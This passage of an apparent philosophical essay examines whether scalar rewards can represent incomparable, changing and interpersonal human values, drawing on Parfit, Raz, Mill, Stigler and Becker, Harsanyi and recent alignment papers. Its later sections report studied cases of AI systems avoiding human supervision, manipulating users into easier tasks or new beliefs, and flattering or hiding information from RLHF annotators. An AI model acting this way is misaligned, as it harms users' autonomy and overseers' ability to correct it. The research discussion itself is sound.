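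Derek Parfit and James Griffin described options like these as roughly equal. Parfit imagined judges comparing two poets and a novelist for a prize. They cannot place the First Poet above or below the Novelist, but they find the Second Poet a little better than the First. It does not follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist, because judges can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a novelist.

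Giving each writer a range of scores, and ranking one writer above another only if the whole range is higher, can represent Parfit's example but fails when a second novelist is added. If the First Poet scores exactly 50, the Second exactly 51 and the Novelist anywhere from 45 to 55, the ranges match Parfit's judgements. But if a Second Novelist is slightly better than the first, and the judges cannot rank the Second Novelist against either poet, the ranges no longer work. The Second Novelist's range must start above 55 to be higher than the first Novelist's, which ranks the Second Novelist above both poets. No other choice of ranges avoids this problem.

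Raz also gives an argument that does not involve small improvements. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because he denies that people who choose the money act against reason. Chang replies that incomparability is symmetrical, while people's attitudes toward trading friendship and money are not. Someone who would refuse to sell a friendship might gladly pay for one if that were possible. This suggests that friendship outranks money, at least up to some threshold, and a scalar can represent such a ranking when outcomes are certain.

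### Vagueness and ignorance

John Broome argues that the careers look incomparable only because "better than" is vague. He imagines comparing one musical career with a range of legal careers, from much worse than it to much better. Some in the middle seem neither better nor worse than the musical career. If Raz is right, it is false that these legal careers are better, but Broome thinks it is neither true nor false, like the claim that a man with thinning hair is bald.

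Broome argues that there is no middle zone where it is false that either career is better. He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. If there were such a zone, its upper edge would presumably be blurred. For some legal careers near that edge, it would be false that music is better and unclear whether law is better. But the principle implies that law is better in those cases, so the edge would not be blurred after all.

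According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers have found many counterexamples to the collapsing principle. A simpler argument seems stronger. Evaluative words are often vague anyway, so if vagueness explains hard choices, we don't need incomparability or parity to explain them too.

On this view, each reasonable way of making "better" precise could give a complete ranking that a scalar could represent. The scalar would be too precise, like a law that makes everyone an adult on their eighteenth birthday, but it would not have to misrank any clear case.

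Donald Regan holds that one option is always better than, worse than or exactly as good as another, although it can be hard to know which. This is easier to believe about careers, since nobody can foresee how they will turn out, than about a curry and a fruit tart that a diner has just finished. She knows how both tasted, and a slightly better tart might still leave her unable to choose. Regan could answer that people judge even their own recent enjoyment poorly, as Sidgwick found at dinner. If Regan is right, an exact score exists and the only problem is estimating it.

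Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl defend full comparability in *The Case for Comparability* (2023) by looking at how comparative words work. They argue that some inferences are obviously valid, and that only full comparability can explain why. For example, if the legal career is not as good as the musical one, it seems to follow that the musical one is better. But if the careers were incomparable, the first claim would be true and the second false.

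This is a serious problem for anyone who uses ordinary language to claim that two careers are incomparable. It matters less for the version of the argument that concerns preferences, because a person can lack a preference between two careers even if the meaning of "better" guarantees that one is at least as good as the other.

### A set of utility functions

Economists have found a way to use utility to represent the preferences of someone who doesn't rank every pair of options. In 1962 Robert Aumann studied von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without the completeness axiom. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, given suitable versions of the other axioms, a set of utility functions can represent a person's preferences exactly. The person likes one gamble at least as much as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an average utility.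 She strictly prefers it if at least one function also gives it a higher average.

Suppose Maria is choosing between the two careers and has two utility functions, one that favours income and one that favours creative work.

| | Income | Creative work |
|---|---|---|
| A: legal career | 5 | 3 |
| B: musical career | 3 | 5 |
| A+: legal career with a higher salary | 5.1 | 3 |

All three premises hold for Maria. The first function ranks A above B and the second ranks B above A, so she prefers neither. She is not indifferent, because A and B would then have equal scores on both functions. She prefers A+ to A, because it scores 5.1 instead of 5 on the first function and the same for creative work. But she does not prefer A+ to B, because B still scores higher for creative work.

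With only these two functions, no salary would make Maria prefer the legal career to B. That is implausible, because a large improvement usually settles a hard choice. Suppose instead that her utility functions are all the weighted averages of the two columns that put 40% to 60% of the weight on income. At 40%, B scores higher than A+ (4.2 to 3.84), but at 60%, A+ scores higher (4.26 to 3.8), so she still has no preference between them. If the legal career improves to (7, 3), it scores higher than B at both 40% (4.6 to 4.2) and 60% (5.4 to 3.8), so she prefers it.

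The mathematics is equally consistent with several explanations of hard choices. The functions could be different standards that Maria applies, different ways of making "better" precise, or different rankings that are all reasonable. Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity fits the last reading. In his view, one option is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either.

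With more than two options, a chooser also needs a rule for narrowing them down. She could keep every option that no other option beats, or only those that come first on at least one function. In the earlier example, three days offer 10 units of achievement, 10 of rest, or 4 of each. If achievement and rest are the two functions, she could keep the balanced day under the first rule, because neither of the other days beats it, but not under the second, because it comes first on neither function.

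Incomplete preferences seem to leave people open to exploitation. Suppose Maria prefers A+ to A but cannot rank B against either. She is willing to swap A+ for B, and then B for A, which leaves her with something she likes less than what she started with. Johan Gustafsson has used an argument of this kind to defend completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) endorses a reply by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen. Maria can avoid the loss if she never accepts an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. This rule seems sensible, but she has to remember her earlier options to follow it, so a reward based only on the latest step cannot express it.

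### What forced comparisons record

People who label training data often have to pick one of two answers, even if they have no preference. Suppose they split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, but choose A+ over A 95% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, an even split means equal scores, so A, B and A+ must all have the same score. But the 95% rate means that A+ must score about 2.9 more than A. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit puts A+ 0.66 above B and B 0.66 above A.

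| Comparison | What people do | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

A developer who checked the model against the choices would see that it fits badly, but not why. The pattern could arise because half of the people always rank music above both legal careers, the other half always rank it below both, and nearly everyone takes the higher salary. Each person would then have a complete ranking, so the pattern is evidence of incommensurability only if it appears in one person's repeated choices.

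*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes how one person could produce such choices. When she faces incommensurable options, she combines her two utility functions with a weight that varies between occasions. With her two original functions, Maria chooses A over B if the weight on income is above 50%, and A+ over B if it is above about 49%. If her weights vary widely and evenly around 50%, she makes each of these choices about half the time. She chooses A+ over A whenever income has any weight, though occasional slips could lower that rate to 95%.

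To a developer who assumes that she has one utility function, her choices look like errors. Benavoli and colleagues derive an approximation in which the size of the apparent error between options *x* and *y* is proportional to

$$\left|\,[u_1(x)-u_1(y)]-[u_2(x)-u_2(y)]\,\right|$$

For A and B this is |2 − (−2)| = 4, and for A+ and A it is 0.1. The apparent noise is therefore 40 times as large when she compares law with music as when she compares two legal careers. A Bradley–Terry model assumes the same amount of noise for every pair, so it cannot reproduce her choices.

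But someone with a complete ranking could make the same choices. Suppose A and B are each worth 4 to her and A+ is worth 4.05. She may easily notice a small difference between two legal careers but miss the same difference between a legal career and a musical one. A scalar reward combined with noise that depends on which options are being compared could then fit all three rates. The choices are evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but her values could still fit on one scale.

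Better evidence would come from letting people say that they cannot choose. If they still cannot choose after one option improves slightly, they were probably not indifferent, although they might just be unsure. Christiano and colleagues let people give this answer about robot clips but left those pairs out of their data. In a small simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, the simulated person could keep both options instead of picking one. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their method recovered the general shape of two hidden utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

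### From hard choices to AI alignment

AI alignment researchers have used hard choices to argue against scalar reward. Spizzirri (2026) draws the broadest conclusion in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that no utility function can represent human values completely. He starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and reasons that a utility function cannot capture this because it ranks every pair of outcomes.

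Spizzirri concludes too quickly that values without a common measure cannot be ranked. Chang notes that Berlin used "incommensurable" for values that people cannot fully realise together, such as justice and mercy. Two values can conflict in this way even if one compromise between them is clearly best. To support his conclusion, Spizzirri needs cases like Raz's careers, in which a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice.

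Benavoli and colleagues worry more specifically that forced choices could lead an AI assistant to avoid human supervision. In their model, the assistant can act, do nothing or let the person decide. Suppose it is certain that A+ is worth 4.05 to the person and B is worth 4, but expects her to choose B half the time. Letting her decide is worth 4.025 on average, so the assistant does better by choosing A+ itself. If she actually has no preference between A+ and B, the assistant has mistaken a gap in her preferences for unreliability. They propose that the assistant should represent her separate utility functions instead, and argue that an instruction to shut down should have lexical priority over its other tasks.

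Benavoli and colleagues' argument identifies a real risk, but it does not show that supervision requires incomplete preferences. The assistant in their example avoids asking because it is certain of the person's utilities. Their own results show that an assistant that assumes a single utility function but is unsure what it is can sometimes do best by asking. And if the person does make mistakes, an assistant that is certain of her separate utility functions still has no reason to ask.

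Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more modest claim that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They propose modelling such decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, combines these evaluations where she can, and then decides using a ranking that may be incomplete. They accept that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a particular task, so a utility function can still work there.

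Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that gaps in an AI system's preferences could make it safer. A general assistant that compares its rewards across tasks has a reason to manipulate its user into setting easier ones. An assistant with no preference between being given one task and another would not have that reason, but could still try to do each task well. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into systems at scale.

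### Choosing without a ranking

A system sometimes has to act even if the options have no ranking. Spizzirri objects that, to act, a system that keeps several objectives separate must use an implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. He thinks an arbitrary choice gives up any claim to be aligned with human values. But if neither career is better, tossing a coin between them does not go against anyone's values. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a choice can be justified as long as no alternative is better, even if the chosen option is not at least as good as all the others.

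A scalar reward can meet Sen's standard. Maria's two scores add up to 8 for both A and B, and to 8.1 for A+. Any career she prefers to another has a higher total, so a system that maximised the total would never choose A when A+ was available. Aumann showed that, under fairly mild conditions, incomplete preferences always have a utility function that gives a preferred option a higher value. A scalar can therefore guide acceptable choices even if it cannot represent the preferences exactly.

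But the total also ranks A+ above B, which Maria does not. This does little harm in a single choice, but if a million people with utilities like Maria's asked an AI system for advice, it would recommend law to all of them because of a difference of 0.1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about systems that steer people towards particular careers in this way before they have formed a preference. Tossing a coin would avoid pushing everyone in the same direction, and asking each person to decide would respect their own view.

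However, the total score alone is not enough to decide when to ask Maria. A+ scores 0.1 more than both A and B. If the system consulted her whenever two scores were within 0.2 of each other, it would ask her to choose between law and music, but it would also ask whether she wanted a higher salary for the same legal job. Different scores could avoid this problem for these three careers. If A, B and A+ scored 0, 0.5 and 1, a threshold of 0.7 would make the system ask only about law and music. But suppose a further pay rise created a third legal career that was clearly better than A+. To avoid asking Maria to choose between the legal careers, the system would need their scores to span at least twice the threshold, so no score for music could be within the threshold of all three. A system that kept separate scores for income and creative work could recognise the pay rises as improvements and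 ask Maria only about law and music.

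## The case that value depends on temperament and habit

Many writers since Aristotle have thought that what is good for someone depends partly on temperament, a lasting disposition to enjoy or dislike certain things. They have thought the same of habituation, the change in what a person enjoys or values that comes from repeated experience or training. Maria, for example, might rank music above law after ten years as a clarinettist and reverse that ranking after ten years as a lawyer. If these writers are right, a score for an activity means little without knowing whose score it is and what point in their life it comes from.

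### Aristotle's good person

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that each species has its own pleasures. He quotes Heraclitus's remark that donkeys would rather have sweepings than gold. Among humans, he says, what delights one person pains another, even though one would expect members of a single species to enjoy the same things.

Aristotle trusts the good person about what is pleasant, just as we trust a healthy person about the taste of honey when someone with a fever does not find it sweet. What a good person enjoys really is pleasant, and what a good person finds repellent is pleasant only to people in a spoiled condition. On this view, one scale is enough, because the good person's ranking is correct and any departure from it is a mistake.

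Aristotle's comparison with fever is limited because he has no independent test of goodness. A doctor can detect a fever with a thermometer, without asking how honey tastes, but Aristotle elsewhere treats enjoying good actions as a sign of good character. Many differences in taste also don't come from anyone being spoiled. The geometers and flute lovers in his examples enjoy different things, and he doesn't fault either group. His standard can therefore exclude disgraceful pleasures, but good people can still rank the remaining ones differently.

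Aristotle also thought that people become good through practice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems change what people want, credits him with the argument that moral education should shape desire through habituation. He therefore trusts a person more after this training than before it.

### Mill on individuality

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people need different conditions in which to develop, as plants need different climates. He thought that fitting a man with a life was no easier than fitting him with a coat, which has to be made to his measure or chosen from a whole warehouse. He wanted people to try different ways of living because a custom can be good in general and still be wrong for a particular person.

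A quantitative hedonist could accept that value depends on temperament and habit, as Bentham did when he listed the circumstances that affect how much pleasure a thing gives. But Mill also valued the act of choosing. He argued that people who plan their own lives have to observe, judge and decide, while those who let the world choose for them need only the ability to imitate. The same career might then be worth more to someone who chose it than to someone whose parents did, so a score would have to reflect how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself.

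This is hard to reconcile with Mill's view that a majority of competent judges settles which of two pleasures is better. If most judges prefer poetry to geometry, poetry counts as the better pleasure even for someone naturally suited to geometry. Mill could answer that the judges rank only broad kinds of pleasure, and that poetry and geometry both use the higher faculties. The majority would then not overrule the geometer, but the judges would settle fewer comparisons.

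Mill thought that people's current choices can fail to show what suits them. In *Utilitarianism* he claims that people lose the capacity for higher pleasures if they neglect it, and in *On Liberty* he complains that some people follow custom for so long that they have no nature of their own left to follow. Letting such people choose for themselves may be right, but their choices are poor evidence about what they could have enjoyed.

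### What twins share

Twin studies give a rough measure of how much temperament contributes to well-being. Identical twins share almost all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in well-being than fraternal twins are, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

The psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen published one of the best-known of these studies, *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, in 1996. Several thousand middle-aged twins from Minnesota answered a questionnaire about their well-being. Genetic differences accounted for between 44% and 52% of the variation in their scores, while income, education, marital status and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3%. After retesting smaller groups four and a half and ten years later, Lykken and Tellegen estimated that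 genes account for close to 80% of the part of well-being that stays stable over such periods. Meike Bartels pooled the available twin studies in 2015 and found that genes accounted for less of the overall variation, 36% for well-being and 32% for satisfaction with life.

These percentages describe differences within a population, not how much of one person's happiness is fixed. Kanwal and Tran cite long-running studies in which personality itself changes through adulthood, generally towards more self-control.

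The studies also measure how happy people are, whereas Mill's claim is about what makes them happy. A cheerful person and a gloomy one might both prefer the clarinet to the law. If temperament added 5 to all of one person's scores, her comparisons would stay the same, because a Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. The extra 5 would mislead only someone who compared her satisfaction ratings with another person's. To support Mill, researchers would have to show that the same activity affects people's happiness differently depending on their temperament.

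### How far people adapt

In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 of their neighbours and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0, the neighbours at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the neighbours, although writers often cite the study as evidence that people get used to anything. Nobody had measured the groups' happiness beforehand, so the study could not show how far anyone had returned to an earlier level.

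Panel studies avoid that problem by questioning the same people every year. Richard Lucas, Andrew Clark, Yannis Georgellis and Ed Diener used fifteen years of answers from more than 24,000 people in Germany. In a 2003 paper, they found that people became more satisfied around the time they married and then, on average, returned to their earlier level. But people varied, and those who had reacted most strongly were still far from their earlier level years later. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), they found that people who lost their jobs recovered only partly, even after finding new work.

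Disability had a larger effect. Lucas followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons from before they became disabled until some years afterwards, and reported in 2007 that their satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations and hardly recovered. People adapt to some changes much more than to others, so a single rule for discounting their satisfaction after a change would often be wrong.

Even a full recovery is hard to interpret. A widow who rates her life 7 out of 10, as she did when her husband was alive, may have found new things to enjoy. Or she may have come to expect less, so that a 7 now stands for a worse life.

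### Sour grapes

The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to describe adaptive preferences, which people form because better options are out of their reach. Suppose an orchestra turns Maria down and she comes to believe that musicians lead miserable lives. Elster would distinguish her from someone who tried orchestral life and disliked it. A preference learned from experience should survive if the options change again, while Maria's might disappear as soon as the orchestra offered her a place. Elster also distinguished adaptive preferences from a taste that someone deliberately cultivates for what they can have, because the fox does not notice that his preferences are changing.

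Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He argued that people who are permanently deprived cannot spend their lives grieving, so they learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what they have a chance of getting. A measure based on pleasure or desire then makes their deprivation look smaller than it is. One example he gave was a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen took the gap as a sign that the widows had learned not to count their own ailments, though they might have been healthier.

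Adapting to what is possible isn't always a loss. In 2009, Donald Bruckner defended many adaptive preferences on the grounds that a person can endorse them on reflection. Someone who is too short for professional basketball and comes to love chess has little reason to regret the change. But endorsement is a weaker test when deprivation has been pervasive, because the deprivation may have shaped the standards people use when they reflect.

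In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes says he does not want them. A reward model trained on his stated preference would score having grapes below having none. Sen objects that such preferences may be the wrong thing to maximise, even when they are recorded accurately. He proposed judging how well people live by what they are able to do and be, which an observer can partly check without asking how satisfied they are.

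### One taste and a growing skill

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker denied that tastes change in these cases at all. The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes". Stigler and Becker took this to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, don't change over time and are the same for everyone, whereas most people take it as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be about taste. If behaviour changes, they argued, an economist should look for a change in incomes or prices, including implicit prices that no shop charges.

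Their main example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that what people want is music *appreciation*, which they produce for themselves out of time and skill. They call the skill consumption capital. It depends on how much music a person has appreciated before and on their education:

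$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots, E_j)$$

Here *M* is the appreciation a person produces in period *j*, *t* is the time spent on music, *S* is skill and *E* is education.

Suppose an hour of opera gives Maria as many units of appreciation as her skill level, while an hour of film always gives her 2 units of enjoyment. She values both kinds of unit equally. When her skill is 1, a three-hour opera is worth 3 and a three-hour film is worth 6, so she chooses the film. After a course of lessons raises her skill to 3, the opera is worth 9, so she chooses the opera. She still values each unit as much as before, but a unit of appreciation now takes her twenty minutes instead of an hour.

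In harmful addiction, by contrast, using heroin lowers a person's capacity to get euphoria from it later. A user might take 10 doses in one month at 10 units of euphoria each, and 16 doses in a later month at 5 units each, so heroin use rises while total euphoria falls from 100 units to 80. Stigler and Becker add that someone who foresaw all this and used heroin anyway would be worse off if others stopped them. That follows from their premises, but it assumes more foresight than many addicts would say they had.

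The theory makes some predictions that an appeal to changing tastes does not. Young people have more years to use a skill, so they have more reason to spend time acquiring it, and interest in music may therefore grow faster in youth than in old age. Stigler and Becker admit, however, that nobody can prove the general thesis directly. Almost any change in behaviour can be explained as a change in some hidden skill, much as almost any violation of the independence axiom disappears if an outcome with regret counts as a different outcome. Testing the theory requires a way to measure skill separately from the behaviour that skill is meant to explain.

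Survey data give this view some support. *Demand*, a chapter on the economics of taste in the arts, reports that Favaro and Frateschi (2007) found that Italians who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians mostly keep to popular music. Practice may have widened the musicians' tastes, but people with wide tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument.

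Temperament is harder for Stigler and Becker to explain than habit. They note in passing that hearing good music increases the demand for it "for some persons!" If two people have the same education and hear the same concerts, but only one comes to love opera, the function that turns experience into skill must differ between them. Stigler and Becker could make temperament another input to that function, but that would explain the difference by something very like taste.

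### The evening after the lessons

Stigler and Becker's reply has a counterpart in the theory of reward. When a reward depends only on the latest step, preferences follow the formula

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and, because the discount γ(*t*) is never negative, a step *t* can narrow the gap between two later histories but can't reverse it. Without lessons, the opera is worth 3 to Maria and the film 6. A course of lessons may therefore make her care less about the difference between the two evenings but can't make her prefer the opera. Yet making people prefer the opera is one of the things music lessons do. Bowling and colleagues discuss a related condition called Memoryless, under which one history is at least as good as another exactly when it remains so after the same step has been added to the beginning of both. Maria's preferences violate it. Raising the discount above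 1 would not help, because only a negative discount could reverse the ranking.

The formula works again if each step includes her skill. "Opera with a skill of 1" and "opera with a skill of 3" are different steps, with rewards of 3 and 9. If the lessons have a reward of −2 and a discount of 1, lessons followed by the opera are worth −2 + 9 = 7, and lessons followed by the film are worth −2 + 6 = 4. The film without lessons is worth 6, so taking the lessons and hearing the opera is her best choice even for a single evening.

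This is Stigler and Becker's solution in another notation. It also saves memory, because one number for skill replaces a list of every concert Maria has attended. But something has to measure that number, and a camera pointed at her seat would record much the same scene before and after the lessons. A reward model that receives only a prompt and an answer has no information about her skill either, though some personalised reward models use a person's earlier choices.

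The example also assumes that Maria ranks whole sequences of lessons and evenings the same way before and after she learns. Before the lessons, she already agrees that a trained listener gets 9 from the opera and that this would be worth having. Suppose instead that she thinks opera lovers are snobs and hopes never to become one, but after the lessons is glad to be one. Recording her skill makes both attitudes easier to describe but does not settle which should count.

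### Whose score counts

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem for AI systems that can change what people want. They give a person a separate reward function for each cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's evaluations. Each function can score any action, even one taken while the person is in a different state.

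In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which would keep him in his original state or return him to it.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from Bob in his original state | 10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts three times and tries to maximise the total of Bob's scores, where each score reflects his preferences at the time of the action. Doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, for a total of 100, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time follow roughly this rule, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

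Using Bob's original scores throughout would protect him, but the same rule would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one. The rule can also harm people whose preferences do change. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that follows his original scores will push him to become one, and will keep encouraging him after he comes to hate the life.

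Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a fault in each.

| Whose scores the system uses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Objections from earlier selves count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system locks in early views, or makes a later self miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The person may have been developing badly anyway |
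| The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at each moment, with the system looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system can plan less |
| One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

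Aristotle judges value by one chosen version of a person, the good person. According to Carroll and colleagues, standard RLHF comes closest to using the person as they are after the interaction, since annotators judge an answer after reading it. A system can then earn more reward by flattering the annotators or hiding information from them.

Another example suggests why no rule works everywhere. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and does not want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would favor Bob's preferences from before the system influenced him, but Diana's from after she exercised. The cases differ in how the change came about, which the scores don't record, so a rule that uses only the scores and how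 they change has to treat the two alike.

Adding scores from different times also assumes that they share a unit. If Bob's scores as a conspiracy theorist were a tenth as large, converting him would score −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, and the system would leave him alone. Comparisons Bob makes in one state can't determine the size of his scores in another. The last rule in the table avoids this problem because it compares each version of Bob's score only with that version's score for doing nothing.

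Carroll and colleagues respond to Stigler and Becker's approach by considering a system that treats Bob's cognitive state as another input to a single reward function. Such a system either implicitly adopts the moment-by-moment rule that converted him or leaves the choice of rule open. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has decided how good each whole history is, a fixed reward can represent that decision if it can depend on the whole history. A scalar can therefore accommodate changing tastes, but someone still has to decide whose judgment it should represent.

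### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will change people's preferences whatever their designers intend, and that this is often good. They object that the most cautious of the eight rules would usually recommend doing nothing. In their proposal, a system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being over time, within five limits on how it may change that person. It should avoid setting the person's short-term wants against their deeper values, and the person should later endorse what happened. It should also limit the size and speed of changes in preference, avoid increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences, and keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

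The limit on factual error helps distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs, whereas Diana can learn to like exercise without believing anything untrue. Judging the change in retrospect is less useful by itself, because Bob would endorse his conversion once he had become a conspiracy theorist.

Limiting how much a system changes someone's preferences requires a baseline. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, and cap both the difference at each step and the total. Suppose Diana's wish to exercise would stay at 2 out of 10 with no trainer, reach 6 with a human trainer and reach 7 with the AI. The AI has moved her by 5 compared with no trainer but by only 1 compared with a human trainer, so a cap of 3 would forbid the change under the first baseline and allow it under the second. Kanwal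 and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right baseline in education. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Under that baseline, a system that left Sen's widows resigned would count as having no influence on them.

The cap applies to average preferences, like the courier firm's limit on average emissions, so a single reward may be unable to express it. Kanwal and Tran offer the proposal as a sketch and do not settle how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences or where to set the caps.

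## Whether different people's values can be added

Bob's scores before and after his conversion had no common unit, and neither do the scores of two different people. Suppose a town has to choose between plans x and y. Ann prefers x by 1 point and Ben prefers y by 10, so the total favours y by 9. But we can divide all of Ben's scores by 100 and they will still match all his choices, including choices between gambles. He then prefers y by only 0.1, and the total favours x by 0.9, although nothing about Ann or Ben has changed.

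An accurate score for each person isn't enough to produce a score for a group. That also requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more from something than another loses. Rewards fitted separately to each person aren't in comparable units, even if they appear to be. If Ann picks x over y 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts x 1 point ahead for her. If Ben picks y over x 95% of the time, it puts y 2.9 points ahead for him. Adding these scores would favour y, but Ben may be more decisive than Ann without caring more about the outcome.

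In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes between comparing people's levels of utility and comparing differences in their utility. He explains that choosing between two plans by adding Ann's and Ben's scores requires comparable differences, so that we can weigh Ann's gain against Ben's loss. It doesn't require comparable levels, since adding 50 to all of Ben's scores raises the total for both plans equally. A rule that helps whoever is worst off does require comparable levels, because we have to know whether that person is Ann or Ben.

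### Whether science can compare satisfactions

In the early twentieth century, many English economists argued that moving money from rich to poor would increase total satisfaction, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has plenty. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) rejected this argument. He accepted that one person values extra pounds less as he gets richer, but denied that this lets us compare his satisfaction with someone else's. Observers who disagree about which of two goods a man prefers can ask him or watch him choose, but no test can settle whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Each man might claim to be the more satisfied, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction.

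Robbins imagined someone who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. He wrote that we could call the claim hateful but could not show that it was wrong. Bentham also had doubts about adding up different people's pleasures, even though his own calculus ends with that step. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes Bentham's remark that one might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears.

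Robbins recognised that people make such comparisons every day. He was willing to assume, for purposes such as taxation, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, and he thought modern societies built on any other assumption would be unstable. He objected only to presenting this convention as a scientific finding, and said he felt indignant when told that he was exactly as capable of satisfaction as his neighbour.

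Harsanyi replied that such comparisons can be mistaken without being meaningless. Someone with a spare concert ticket tries to work out which friend would enjoy the concert most. In Harsanyi's account, the friend's utility depends on their situation and on personal characteristics that have causes of their own, such as genes, education and experience:

$$U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)$$

Here *A* is person *i*'s situation, *R* lists the characteristics, and *V* stands for psychological laws that are the same for everyone. Harsanyi admitted that we know little about *V* and will often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. He also thought some comparisons might be impossible. For example, if a group claims to love an esoteric kind of abstract art that doesn't move him, he may never find out whether they enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves.

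This reply makes sense of the comparisons but does not refute the man who boasts about his caste. He can include caste in *R* and claim that *V* multiplies satisfaction by ten for people like him. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten leaves every choice unchanged, so choices cannot prove him wrong. Refuting him requires other evidence, such as similar bodies and similar reactions to pain, and the assumption that similar causes produce similar feelings. That assumption is reasonable, but a determined sceptic can reject it.

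A decision may not require an exact exchange rate. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) gives the example of Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. In Ann and Ben's case, plan y has the higher total whenever one of Ben's points is worth more than a tenth of one of Ann's. If the town is confident that one of Ben's points is worth between a fifth and five of Ann's, it can choose y without settling the rate. If Ben preferred y by only 2 points, that range would be too wide to rank the plans.

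Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* proposes a common unit, the just-perceivable increment of happiness that Edgeworth used. The wine lover in the earlier example is a problem for this proposal, because she may distinguish more levels of enjoyment than her friend without enjoying herself more. Instead of feelings, the philosopher John Rawls compared people's shares of what he called primary goods, general-purpose resources that are useful whatever a person's aims, and Sen compares what people are able to do and be. But someone then has to decide which resources or abilities matter, and how much.

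### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, presented an argument for adding people's utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. The overall ranking, which covers the whole group, satisfies them too.
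3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if someone also finds it better, it is better overall.

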